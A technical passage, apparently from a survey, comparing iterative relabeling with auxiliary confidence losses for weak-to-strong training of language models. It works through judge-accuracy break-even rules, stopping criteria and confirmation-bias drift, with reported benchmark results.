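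The claim is therefore reasonable for a first round in which the student is more accurate than the labels. In the 1,000-example table, N₁ is 100 and N₂ is 50, so a judge that is right just over a third of the time would be good enough. Later rounds are harder, because a competent judge accepts most of the good proposals early and leaves mostly bad ones. Suppose r = 0.7, the student keeps making the same proposals, and the judge makes a fresh decision each time:

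| Round | Corrections on offer | Mistakes on offer | Judge accuracy needed | Change in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 33% | +55 |
| 2 | 30 | 35 | 54% | +10.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 24.5 | 73% | −1.05 |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rounds, but by the third its decisions make the labels worse. Retraining can prevent this by producing new corrections. Another precaution is to keep a record of rejected proposals, so that the judge doesn't reconsider the same bad answer every round.

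A judge's overall accuracy can also hide a bias. For example, a judge that favors the student's answers because they are long and confident might accept 90% of the corrections but reject only 30% of the mistakes. If the student proposes 100 corrections and 150 mistakes, 54% of the judge's decisions are right, but the dataset ends up with 15 fewer correct labels. A judge that favors its own earlier answers has the opposite bias, which is safer because it lets few mistakes through, although it also blocks many corrections.

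### Human annotators with little time

Ye and colleagues also tried ILR with online workers, who wrote answers to 1,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, with one to two minutes for each. Llama 3 70B was the student. In each of two rounds, workers compared 1,000 pairs of answers for ILR and another 1,000 for DPO, spending 30 seconds to a minute on each pair. Only choices made with at least moderate confidence counted. ILR could replace at most 10% of the answers, or 100, in each round.

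ILR improved the student in both rounds and finished ahead of DPO. DPO improved quickly and then leveled off with a weak penalty, and improved slowly with a strong one. For more than 20% of the questions in each round of ILR, workers were at least moderately confident that the student's answer was better, so the cap excluded about half of these label changes.

The study's results are encouraging, but its setting was easier than the problem it is meant to represent. The results looked most like those of the simulations with unreliable answers and a reliable judge, and Ye and colleagues conclude that comparing these answers was fairly easy even under time pressure. They also compared caps of 10%, 20% and 30% after the first round and kept the one whose trained students GPT-4o rated highest. GPT-4o was a better source of feedback than the workers whose errors the study was about.

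### Relabeling the questions a supervisor is unsure about

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, choose labels to replace by the supervisor's uncertainty. Their method has two stages:

1. The weak model answers each math question ten times. Its confidence is the share of the ten that give the most common answer. Questions above a confidence threshold form set A, and the student finetunes on them.
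2. That student answers the discarded questions several times. Those on which its own answers are consistent enough form set B. A fresh copy of the strong model then finetunes on A and B together.

The second stage discards the weak model's answers to the uncertain questions without comparing them with the student's. The student did not train on those questions in the first stage, so its answers to them are automatically held-out predictions. But no step checks the answers in set A, so the supervisor's consistent mistakes there stay in the data.

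The second stage exists because filtering removes hard questions along with wrong answers. As the filtering threshold rose, the average difficulty of the remaining MATH problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% of the data to 4.3%. When Llama 3 trained only on questions where all ten answers agreed, it did worse than its supervisor.

Shi and colleagues report these PGRs. For the math tasks, each figure is the best one over many thresholds.

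| Supervisor and student | Task | Naive finetuning | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | GSM8K | 7.2% | 98.6% | 120.5% |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | MATH | 36.2% | 112.8% | 121.3% |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | GSM8K | 51.4% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | MATH | 65.9% | 119.5% | 126.8% |
| Qwen, 1.8B and 7B | Science questions | 56.5% | 62.9% | 66.1% |
| Qwen, 1.8B and 14B | Science questions | 49.5% | 57.7% | 60.8% |

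A PGR above 100% means the student beat the copy trained on true solutions. The supervisors were instruction-tuned models, whose detailed solutions may be better training material than the benchmark's own, so the ceiling was probably too low. Some of the gaps are also small. For example, Llama 3's PGR of 120.5% on GSM8K reflects an accuracy of 81.5%, compared with 74.8% for the supervisor and 80.4% for the ceiling.

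Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which only filters. The second stage did not improve performance at every threshold, although Shi and colleagues say it did. On GSM8K, it beat the first-stage model it built on for all 16 threshold combinations with Llama 3 and for 12 of 16 with DeepSeek. On MATH, it did so for 8 of 13 combinations with DeepSeek and only 4 of 15 with Llama 3. Llama 3's best MATH result was 0.8 points above its best first-stage result, or four questions on a 500-question test. Choosing the right thresholds would have required true labels.

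The consistency check in the second stage seems to matter. With Llama 3 on GSM8K, Shi and colleagues compared adding only the consistent answers with adding all of them, for four first-stage thresholds. Adding only the consistent answers raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Adding all of them lowered it at three thresholds and left it unchanged at the fourth. The ILR ablation also found that unselected replacement does harm, but here the student's own consistency was a good enough filter without the supervisor.

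They also ran a third stage with DeepSeek, in which the newest student answered the remaining questions. On GSM8K, the successive gains were 8.7, 1.8 and 0.8 points. On MATH, the third stage added 0.6 points, or three questions. These results again come from the best of three thresholds. On each dataset, the other two thresholds gave slightly lower accuracy than the second stage.

### Chains of larger and larger models

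Burns and colleagues tried a chain of increasingly large models in 2023, and it clearly helped only on chess puzzles, probably because supervision there worked much better across a small gap in model size than across a large one. Suppose four models would reach 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy with true labels. Each model after the first is trained on labels from the one before it and recovers 40% of the gap between that model's actual accuracy and its own accuracy with true labels (a PGR of 40%). Accuracy then goes from 60% to 64%, 70.4% and 78.2%. Going directly from the smallest to the largest with a PGR of 5% would reach only 61.5%. On reward modeling, PGR was low to begin with, so a chain had little to build on.

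A chain also requires a series of intermediate models. Relabeling is the better fit when there is only one strong student, or when the supervisor can compare old and new answers.

### What theory predicts for later rounds

Das and colleagues proved that retraining on predicted labels can help, but their proof covers only a single round. A classifier trained on labels flipped at random with probability p makes most of its errors near the boundary between the classes. When it is retrained on its own predictions, the labels away from that boundary are therefore nearly clean.

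In each of their error bounds, the dominant term shrinks exponentially with the amount of data. Its exponent is proportional to (1 − 2p)² for the first training run but to 1 − 2p after retraining. With p = 0.45, these factors are 0.01 and 0.1, so label noise slows the decrease much less after retraining. The number of examples must be at least on the order of d/(1 − 2p)², up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of features. With far fewer, the first classifier would be no more accurate than its labels.

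Das and colleagues also found that retraining on predicted labels can help even when they are slightly less accurate than the given ones. In one CIFAR-100 test, the predicted labels were 66.5% accurate and the given labels 68.1%, but retraining on the predicted labels still raised test accuracy from 55.8% to 57.0%. One possible reason is that random errors disrupt training more than errors that follow a simple pattern. A weak supervisor's errors already follow patterns, so this benefit may not carry over to weak supervision.

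The analysis by Javanmard and colleagues covers any number of rounds. They consider two classes whose examples form clouds around opposite points, each at distance γ from the origin. With α features per training example, the quality of the model after round t is a single number η, which the optimal retraining rule updates by

η²ₜ₊₁ = (γ²/α) · E[(2qₜ − 1)²]

Here qₜ is the posterior probability of the positive class, given the model's latest prediction and the original noisy label. The test error is Φ(−γη/√(η² + 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a larger η means fewer errors. Since (2q − 1)² is at most 1, η cannot exceed γ/√α. Training on true labels gives this value, so in this model repeated correction can approach the accuracy of training on true labels but not exceed it.

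With γ = 2, α = 1, equal classes and 30% of labels flipped, the formula gives a test error of about 10.6% after the first training run, 4.2% after one round of retraining and 3.9% after two. Training on true labels would give 3.7%. Nearly all the benefit comes in the first round of retraining, even though the rule is optimal and the flips are random. Systematic errors would leave a larger gap from the true-label result, because the student's predictions and the noisy labels would often be wrong on the same examples.

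The optimal rule combines each new prediction with the *original* label, not the previous round's result. ILR instead overwrites the stored answer, so a mistaken change erases the supervisor's original answer. Any multi-round scheme can easily keep the original labels and use them in each comparison.

### When to stop

Das and colleagues used a validation set with clean labels to decide when to stop training, and Shi and colleagues picked their thresholds by test accuracy. A project without true labels has to make these choices using weaker signals.

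Zhang and colleagues' progressive correction repeats its loop at each threshold until no label changes. When few labels change, another round would do little, but the labels may have settled on the student's mistakes. If many labels switch back and forth between rounds, the student's predictions are unstable and the loop is mostly adding noise.

**The supervisor's acceptance rate.** In the human study by Ye and colleagues, workers chose the student's answers less often in the second round. They suggest that the answers had become too complex for the workers to judge, or that the student was no longer reliably better. Either would be a reason to stop. The judge-accuracy condition turns this signal into a rule. If every proposal either fixes or breaks a label, the labels stop improving when the share of accepted proposals falls to

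2r(1 − r)

For a judge that is right 70% of the time, this is 42%. In the three-round example above, the acceptance rates are 57%, 48% and 41%, so the rule correctly rejects the third round. The rule requires an estimate of r, which can come from a few hundred comparisons with known answers on similar questions. It works poorly for a judge whose accuracy is close to 50%, because the acceptance rate then hardly changes with the quality of the proposals. Pairs in which both answers are wrong also distort the rate.

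**Agreement with reserved weak labels.** Before the first round, set aside some weakly labeled examples and never train on them or change them. On two-class questions, if the supervisor's errors are independent of the student's, the two agree with probability

sa + (1 − s)(1 − a)

where s and a are their accuracies. With a = 0.75, an increase in s from 0.80 to 0.85 raises agreement from 65% to 67.5%. A clear fall in agreement is then a reason to stop. The independence assumption is the weakness here. A student that learns to copy the supervisor's systematic errors will agree more, and one that corrects them will agree less.

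None of these signals is reliable enough to justify repeating the correction without a set limit. With ILR, the student's accuracy peaked in the third round in the only setting with exact figures. With Shi and colleagues' method, gains were small after the first stage. Two rounds are a sensible default, with a third only if the supervisor still accepts proposals at well above the break-even rate. If the student alone decides the changes, there is no acceptance rate to watch, so one round is safer unless someone can check a sample of the changed labels.

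## How relabeling differs from an auxiliary confidence loss

Relabeling takes at least two stages of training, one to get the student's predictions and another to learn from the changed labels. An *auxiliary confidence loss* is meant to make the same correction in a single run. This extra training term rewards the student for confidence in its own current predictions and doesn't change the stored labels. Later work builds on the version from Burns and colleagues, who got their best results on language classification with it.

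### The loss and its blended target

Take a two-class task. For one training example, let w be the supervisor's probability for class 1, f the student's current probability for class 1, and h the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h)

where CE(f, q) = −q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f) is the cross-entropy between a prediction f and a target q. The first term rewards the student for matching the weak label. The second rewards it for moving further toward the class it already favors, and the weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

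Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the two terms combine into one:

L = CE(f, (1 − α)w + αh)

In effect, the student trains on a blend of the weak label and its own rounded prediction. Reed and colleagues' hard bootstrapping has the same form, but Burns and colleagues round the prediction differently and change α during training.

The auxiliary confidence loss rounds the student's prediction f by comparing it with a threshold. For each batch, the small group of examples used in one training step, the threshold is set so that exactly half the examples exceed it. Suppose a batch of four has student probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would put all four in class 1. The balanced threshold falls between 0.7 and 0.8, so the last two count as class 0. This keeps the loss from rewarding a student that puts everything in the same class.

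The balanced threshold assumes that the classes are equally common, which was roughly true for Burns and colleagues because they had balanced their datasets. For other data, they recommend estimating the class shares from the weak labels. They consider the method practical only with few classes. The method made little difference for most models and datasets, but a large difference in a few cases.

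The threshold also adds some noise because it splits every batch evenly, while a random batch of 32 (the size used in the experiments) from a balanced dataset often has a few more or fewer than 16 examples of class 1. Even if the student ranked every example perfectly, about 7% of its rounded predictions would be wrong. Those errors fall on the examples nearest the threshold and change when the data is reshuffled, so they probably do little lasting harm.

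The weight α rises linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. This *warm-up* lets the student learn something about the task before the loss starts reinforcing its predictions.

### When the blend overturns a weak label

Suppose the weak label favors class 1 but the student's rounded prediction is 0. The target is then (1 − α)w, which favors class 0 whenever

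w < 1 / [2(1 − α)]

The table gives the target for class 1 in this situation:

| Weak label w | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.350 | 0.175 |
| 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.450 | 0.225 |
| 1.0 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

At α = 0.75, the target favors the student in every disagreement, even if the supervisor is certain. At α = 0.5, it favors the student over any soft label and is tied if the label is hard. α reaches its final value only at the end of the warm-up, but the target can switch to the student's answer before then. With a final α of 0.75, it switches about 8% of the way through training for a weak label of 0.7 and about 13% of the way through for a hard label.

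The loss is therefore not very selective, because it applies the same α whether the student gives its preferred class a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. For the largest students, using it after the warm-up is much like changing every disputed label, except that the new labels are soft. By the break-even rule, this should help only if the student's current predictions are more accurate than the weak labels.

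The target also depends on which side of the threshold the student is on. With w = 0.7, α = 0.75 and the threshold fixed at 0.5 for simplicity, the target is 0.175 if the student's probability is below 0.5 and 0.925 if it is above. Training moves the student toward whichever target applies, so both answers are stable. Once α reaches 0.5, a soft weak label can no longer pull the student across the threshold on that example. Only what the student learns from other examples can do that, so its early predictions are important.

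### What differs in practice

| | Confidence loss | Relabeling |
|---|---|---|
| Student's prediction updated | At every training step | Once per round |
| Source of the prediction | The model being trained | Preferably a copy that did not train on the example |
| Examples affected | All | Those that meet a rule |
| What changes | The target for one step | The stored label |
| Training afterwards | Continues | Restarts from the base model |
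| Training compute | About one run | About two runs per round with cross-labeling |
| Written answers | Corrected one token at a time | Replaced whole |

The weak supervisor mislabeled the cancer question from the first section, giving it a label of 0.35. Relabeling changes the stored label to "correct". With the confidence loss at α = 0.75, the target is 0.84 if the student's current prediction is above the batch's threshold and 0.09 if it is below. The target can switch between these values during training without leaving a record.

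Updating the prediction at every step means that if the student improves during training, its targets improve too, and a mistaken correction can be reversed without another round. The disadvantage is that the student may already have learned the weak label it is supposed to correct. This matters less during the first pass through the data, when the student predicts each example before training on it. Burns and colleagues trained for up to two passes on the language tasks.

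Relabeling produces a list of changed labels that someone can check, and reverse if necessary, before the next training run. With the confidence loss, comparing the trained student's predictions with the weak labels gives a similar list, but only after the student has learned from those corrections.

The loss also changes the targets where student and supervisor agree. At α = 0.75, if both prefer class 1 and w = 0.7, the target is 0.925. Every target is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75, so a student that fits them well will rarely give probabilities near 0.5. Its probabilities are then a poor guide to how likely it is to be right.

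The confidence loss is harder to use with written answers. A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and during finetuning it predicts each token from the tokens before it in the training answer. The student's "own prediction" is its most likely next token given the supervisor's text so far. In the earlier roommate problem, the weak solution left out a doubling. Given the text "10 + 5 =", the student would also predict 15, so its own prediction supports the mistake. It might have predicted a different token earlier, where the doubling belonged, but the rest of the weak solution would not follow from that token. Relabeling avoids this problem by having the student write a whole new solution.

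### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested the loss on their 22 language classification datasets. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student did almost as well as the same model trained on true labels.

With the auxiliary confidence loss, smaller students did slightly worse than with naive finetuning. The loss also helped little or did harm when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models performed worse even with true labels. This fits the break-even rule, since the student's predictions there were probably little better than the weak labels. But the largest students also had a higher α, so their advantage may not come from size alone.

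Burns and colleagues guarded reasonably well against overtuning by choosing their settings on smaller models and 8 of the datasets, and keeping the full GPT-4 model and most of the other datasets for the final test.

The students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, because the loss reduced agreement mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, students matched the true labels more often than the weak labels they had trained on. When the gap between the models was large, choosing the stopping point by true labels instead of weak ones added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with about 15 under naive finetuning. This is further evidence that students trained with the loss had learned less of the supervisor's error pattern by the end of training.

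In another experiment, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor very easy to copy by adding a sentence to every question that stated whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. The average PGR fell to 0.002 with naive finetuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. A few tasks still improved noticeably, but in most cases the student had no disagreement with the supervisor for the loss to strengthen. Cross-labeling would probably fail here too, because a student that had learned to read the supervisor's opinion from the question would do the same on examples it had not trained on.

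### Simpler losses and why they may do less

Burns and colleagues also tried losses that push the student's probability away from 0.5 without rounding it first. One rewards the squared distance from 0.5, and another uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. These losses helped when training only a linear classifier on top of a frozen model, but in full finetuning they generally did worse than the main loss. They also did poorly on very unbalanced data or without the balancing step.

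The *product loss* multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class and rescales them to sum to 1. Its target for class 1 is

wf / [wf + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

The product loss looks like the posterior labels described earlier, with the weak label's probability in place of the supervisor's error rates. It beat naive finetuning on two language tasks but did worse than the main loss. The target's log-odds are the sum of the student's and supervisor's log-odds, so the target always lies closer to the supervisor's preferred class than the student's current prediction does, and the loss never reinforces the student's disagreement with the supervisor. For example, if the weak label is w = 0.7 and the student's prediction is f = 0.1, the target is 0.21. The student therefore moves toward the weak label much more slowly than under naive finetuning, where the target is 0.7.

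A version that used the geometric mean of the probabilities gave no improvement. Its target averages the log-odds of the student and the weak supervisor, so the student stops changing only when its prediction f equals the weak label w. Naive finetuning leads to the same point, which may explain the result.

A practical advantage of the product loss is that its target doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch, so Burns and colleagues suggested that it could work for generated text.

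### Later tests on classification and generated text

In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the confidence loss with five small supervisors on two tasks. The student was Qwen-7B for SciQ, the science dataset that contains the cancer question, and Llama-2-7B for *slot filling*, in which a model writes out details from a request to a home assistant, such as the name of a restaurant.

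To use soft labels on text, they first had to match tokens. The supervisor and student may split the same word differently, so the supervisor's token probabilities don't transfer directly. Cui and colleagues' solution has three steps:

1. Multiply the supervisor's probabilities for the pieces of a word to get a probability for the whole word.
2. Divide that probability among the student's pieces of the word, giving lower values to the pieces where the student is less confident.
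3. Fill in the probabilities of all other tokens by rescaling the student's own distribution.

In a word with two pieces, each piece gets a share of the word's log-probability proportional to e^(−c), where c is the student's confidence at that piece. If the word has a probability of 0.5 and the student's confidence is 0.9 at the first piece and 0.4 at the second, the pieces get probabilities of 0.77 and 0.65, which multiply to 0.5.

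The table shows the average PGR over three training runs, without and with the confidence loss:

| Supervisor | SciQ, without | SciQ, with | Slot filling, without | Slot filling, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.54 | 0.71 | −0.07 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| TinyLlama | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.00 | −0.25 |

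On SciQ, the loss raised accuracy with every supervisor, by 0.6 to 3.4 points. These gains are much smaller than the largest ones in the original experiments, but the gap between the models was also much smaller.

On slot filling, it reduced PGR with four of the five supervisors. The evidence of harm is weak, because the drops were only about 0.6 to 1.4 points on the task's 100-point scale, and results varied by roughly that much between training runs. The drops look larger in PGR because the supervisors were within 7 to 10 points of the ceiling. But the consistent benefit on classification did not appear on text.

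Cui and colleagues also combined all five supervisors. In their Bayesian method, the student predicts a distribution over the supervisors' possible opinions instead of matching each label separately, and the confidence loss adds the student's own prediction as a further opinion. Adding the confidence loss raised PGR from 0.63 to 0.83 on SciQ and from 0.63 to 0.67 on slot filling, though the slot-filling gain was well within the variation between runs. When they instead averaged the losses for the five supervisors, adding the confidence loss reduced PGR on slot filling from 0.61 to 0.33. Using more supervisors was therefore not enough to make the confidence loss reliable on text.

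### A comparison with selective relabeling

Lang and colleagues compared the confidence loss directly with a form of relabeling. Their method, selective weak-to-strong generalization, uses the student's own label on the questions that a classifier picks, as described earlier. For the other questions it uses a *smoothed* weak label:

new label = 0.9 × (weak label) + 0.1 × (weighted average of labels in the batch)

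The average gives more weight to questions that the student represents similarly, and it includes the student's labels for questions the student probably knows. Smoothing can overturn a weak label only if it is close to even, between about 0.44 and 0.56. Larger corrections have to come from the classifier's selection.

The method is a hybrid of relabeling and an auxiliary confidence loss. It replaces labels for selected questions, as relabeling does, but selects them within training batches. Lang and colleagues did not test held-out predictions followed by a restart.

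All students in the comparison were Qwen-14B. BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA tests commonsense reading. Each cell gives the accuracy with GPT-2 as supervisor, then with the better 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor:

| Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 64.7 / 83.8 | 64.9 / 78.9 | 67.2 / 79.1 |
| Naive finetuning | 77.9 / 88.1 | 65.9 / 80.9 | 72.0 / 81.4 |
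| Confidence loss | 82.2 / 89.5 | 62.2 / 82.5 | 73.4 / 81.3 |
| Product loss | 81.6 / 89.4 | 61.0 / 82.5 | 73.4 / 83.0 |
| Adaptive loss | 74.0 / 89.6 | 62.8 / 81.8 | 67.8 / 80.1 |
| Reverse KL loss | 78.5 / 88.6 | 66.3 / 82.6 | 74.1 / 82.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon loss | 80.0 / 88.8 | 65.8 / 83.3 | 72.0 / 81.8 |
| Selective method | 83.3 / 90.6 | 68.6 / 83.4 | 75.1 / 83.9 |
| Trained on true labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

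The adaptive loss adjusts its weighting based on the difference between soft and hard labels. The reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon losses measure the distance between the student's prediction and the weak label differently, to make training less sensitive to label errors.

The selective method had the highest accuracy in all six cases. It beat the confidence loss by 0.9 to 2.5 points in five of them and by 6.4 points on BoolQ with GPT-2. Compared with naive finetuning, the confidence loss raised accuracy in four cases, made almost no difference in one, and lowered accuracy in the BoolQ case with GPT-2, where the student ended up less accurate than its supervisor (a PGR of −10.8%).

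That failure shows a large gap between supervisor and student is not enough for the confidence loss to work. On BoolQ, the naive student was only one point more accurate than GPT-2, so the loss had few good corrections to reinforce. On SciQ, the naive student was 13 points more accurate than the same supervisor, and the loss added another 4.3 points.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the confidence loss. To train the classifier, Lang and colleagues used true answers from ARC, another set of science questions, and the methods that rely only on a modified loss had no access to them. An ablation with the Qwen supervisor shows how much these answers may have contributed:

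| Version | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full selective method | 90.60 | 83.39 | 83.85 |
| Without smoothing | 90.23 | 83.11 | 83.12 |
| Classifier trained but not used to select labels | 89.98 | 82.56 | 82.27 |
| Smoothing only, no classifier | 89.86 | 82.28 | 81.36 |
| Confidence loss | 89.50 | 82.53 | 81.34 |
| Naive finetuning | 88.10 | 80.85 | 81.37 |

In the third version, the student learned from the true ARC answers alongside the weak labels, but no weak label changed. This alone produced about three quarters of the full method's gain over naive finetuning on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. It also matched or beat the confidence loss on all three tasks. Using the classifier to replace labels, without smoothing, added only 0.3 to 0.9 points.

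Differences that small are hard to trust without repeated runs, and Lang and colleagues report no error bars. SciQ's standard test set has 1,000 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point. Consistent improvement on three tasks is encouraging, but the results don't establish that relabeling is better than the confidence loss when both have the same information.

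The classifier may also be unreliable on tasks unlike those it was trained on. Lang and colleagues measured how often it scored a question the student could answer above one the student couldn't, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on ARC did so 89% of the time on SciQ and about 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but 64% on Winogrande (commonsense puzzles). On GSM8K the figure was 48%, so selecting labels by this score would be no better than selecting them at random.

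The other main experiments don't settle which method works better. Burns and colleagues did not test a stored relabeling scheme against their confidence loss, Ye and colleagues compared ILR with DPO, and Somerstep and colleagues had only a rough stand-in for the confidence loss. A fair comparison would use the same student, weak labels and compute for both methods, and give both or neither access to extra true labels.

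### Choosing or combining them

For classification with few classes, the confidence loss is a good first choice if the student is clearly more accurate than its supervisor. It needs little extra code or compute, and its best results are on this kind of task. A few hundred examples with true labels are enough to detect a large difference in accuracy between student and supervisor. If the difference is too small to detect, the BoolQ result is a reason to avoid a high α.

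Relabeling is the better choice for written answers, and for classification when people can inspect the proposed changes. It is also better when the corrected dataset will train several models, because the confidence loss affects only the model trained with it. If certain kinds of weak label are known to be reliable, a relabeling rule can leave them unchanged, whereas the standard confidence loss treats all examples alike.

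Relabeling can be combined with the confidence loss by using the loss to train the student copies that make held-out predictions. Holding out examples does not prevent these copies from learning the supervisor's systematic errors, but the confidence loss may reduce how many they learn. Because the loss makes their probabilities more extreme, a cap on the number of labels changed would be safer than a fixed threshold. Lang and colleagues' comparison does not include this combination, so its benefit is unproven.

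The final student should then train on the changed labels with the ordinary loss, because a confidence loss would count the student's prediction twice. Suppose a relabeling rule has combined all the evidence and kept a label with a posterior of 0.53. If the student predicts the opposite label, a confidence loss with α = 0.75 lowers the target to 0.13, which reverses the decision. It would also lower a posterior of 0.23 to 0.06, so the student would train on a fairly uncertain correction as if it were almost certain.

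## How errors reinforce themselves and the labels drift toward the student's beliefs

Relabeling and the confidence loss both train the student on its own predictions, so both can make its mistakes worse. With relabeling, this happens in four steps:

1. The student is confident of a wrong answer, and the relabeling rule stores that answer as the label.
2. The next student trains on it and becomes more confident of the same mistake, on this question and on similar ones.
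3. Similar questions that were just below the confidence threshold now exceed it, so the rule changes their labels too.
4. The following student trains on even more examples of the mistake.

Suppose the dataset has 100 questions on which the confusion behind the acid snow example pulls the student toward the wrong answer, and the supervisor has labeled all of them correctly. The threshold is 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every ten changed labels add 0.5 to the student's log-odds for the wrong answer on the remaining questions. The table gives the student's probability for the wrong answer, round by round, until the label changes:

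| Questions | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 (changed) | | | |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.903 (changed) | | |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.93 (changed) | |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 (changed) |

Ten labels change in the first round, but after four rounds all 100 are wrong, including 40 for which the student initially gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.60. The threshold stays at 0.9 throughout, but more of the student's answers pass it as the student becomes more confident.

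Held-out predictions don't prevent this, because the copy that relabels one half of the data learns the mistake from labels already changed in the other half.

### Confirmation bias and drift

*Confirmation bias* occurs when training a model on its own predictions strengthens its errors. *Drift* occurs when the labels move, over rounds, away from what the supervisor meant and toward what the student already believed. Both occur in the example above, but either can occur without the other.

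Suppose a supervisor gives a wrong answer a soft label of 0.6, and the student, having learned the same mistake, gives it 0.8. If the scheme stores the student's probability as the new label, the next student may give that answer an even higher probability. The label still favors the same wrong answer, only more strongly, so this is confirmation bias with little or no drift.

The opposite happens in the earlier physics example, where relabeling removes the rule that answers need units. The student may be as good at physics as before, but the labels now follow a different grading scheme. Checking the labels against the true answers to the physics problems would not reveal this, because those answers don't include the rule about units.

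How fast labels drift depends partly on which label each round starts from. Suppose each new label is 80% the old label and 20% the student's prediction. If the old label is the previous round's blend, the supervisor's original label has a weight of 0.8^t after t rounds, which is 51% after three rounds and 33% after five. If every round uses the original label instead, its weight stays at 80%.

### A loss that overall accuracy hides

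Relabeling can ruin one part of a dataset while the overall numbers improve. Suppose the weak labels are 80% right everywhere. On 90% of the data, relabeling raises their accuracy to 90%. On the other 10%, the student is confidently wrong about every question, and accuracy falls to 0. With 10,000 two-class examples, the changes might look like this:

| | Main part | Bad slice | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
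| Examples | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Right before relabeling | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 (80%) |
| Wrong labels corrected | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Right labels spoiled | 100 | 800 | 900 |
| Right after relabeling | 8,100 | 0 | 8,100 (81%) |

Overall accuracy rises by a point. The student is right in 53% of the disagreements, so applying the break-even rule to the whole dataset would mean changing all the disputed labels. The loss on the slice would stay hidden until the slice made up more than a ninth of the data, because only then would overall accuracy fall below 80%.

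Relabeling leaves the next student worse off on this slice than the first. Four in five of the original labels contradicted the first student's false belief, so better training might have corrected it. Every label now supports the belief, so no later round can correct it from those labels.

### Early evidence from image classifiers

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that self-training can fail badly when there are few reliable labels. They trained a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10 photographs, most of them unlabeled. After a warm-up on the labeled images, they used the network's predictions as soft labels for the rest. They updated those labels after each of 400 passes through the data, without restarting the network. The labeled images kept their true labels.

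Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a minimum number of labeled images in each batch. With 500 labels and batches of 100, a batch would otherwise contain only about one. The other was *mixup*, which trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, which discourages extreme probabilities. The validation errors were:

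| Method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With at least 16 labeled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Without the remedies, the network became much more certain of its wrong predictions as training went on. The measure of certainty was the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's prediction, averaged over the images it got wrong. This cross-entropy rises as a prediction concentrates on one class.

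For comparison, training on the labeled images alone gave test errors of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. The comparison is rough because those runs used extra regularization and a different evaluation set, but it suggests that with 500 labels, plain pseudo-labeling was worse than ignoring the unlabeled images, and with 4,000 it was clearly better.

How well the remedies worked depended on their settings and on the network. Raising the minimum to 64 labeled images per batch increased the error with 500 labels from 13.7% to 19.4%. On a different network, using both remedies still left an error of 29.5%, because the network fitted the wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the labeled images. Additional regularization and more varied training images reduced this error to 10.9%.

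*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias gets worse with fewer labels. The extent of the bias depended on how accurate the pseudo-labels were early in training, and extra pseudo-labels helped more when added early. This is a reason to apply the strictest relabeling rule in the first round, since later rounds build on the changes made then.

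These results don't carry over directly to weak supervision. Every example in a relabeling scheme starts with a label that is probably right, which is better than starting with none. But the labels that stabilized the image classifiers were correct, while a weak supervisor's original labels contain errors.

### What happened when language models relabeled everything

Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, tested a crude form of relabeling on language models. They used Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters, with each smaller model supervising the next larger one. The training data combined eight datasets covering mathematics, science, planning, logic and several kinds of commonsense reasoning. The student trained on the weak labels and then relabeled the same data. A second version of the student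 trained on the new labels.

The second version did worse than the first. Training on both sets of labels together worked better than training on the student's labels alone, but worse than training on the weak labels alone. Zhou and colleagues report these results only in charts, which makes the size of the loss hard to judge.

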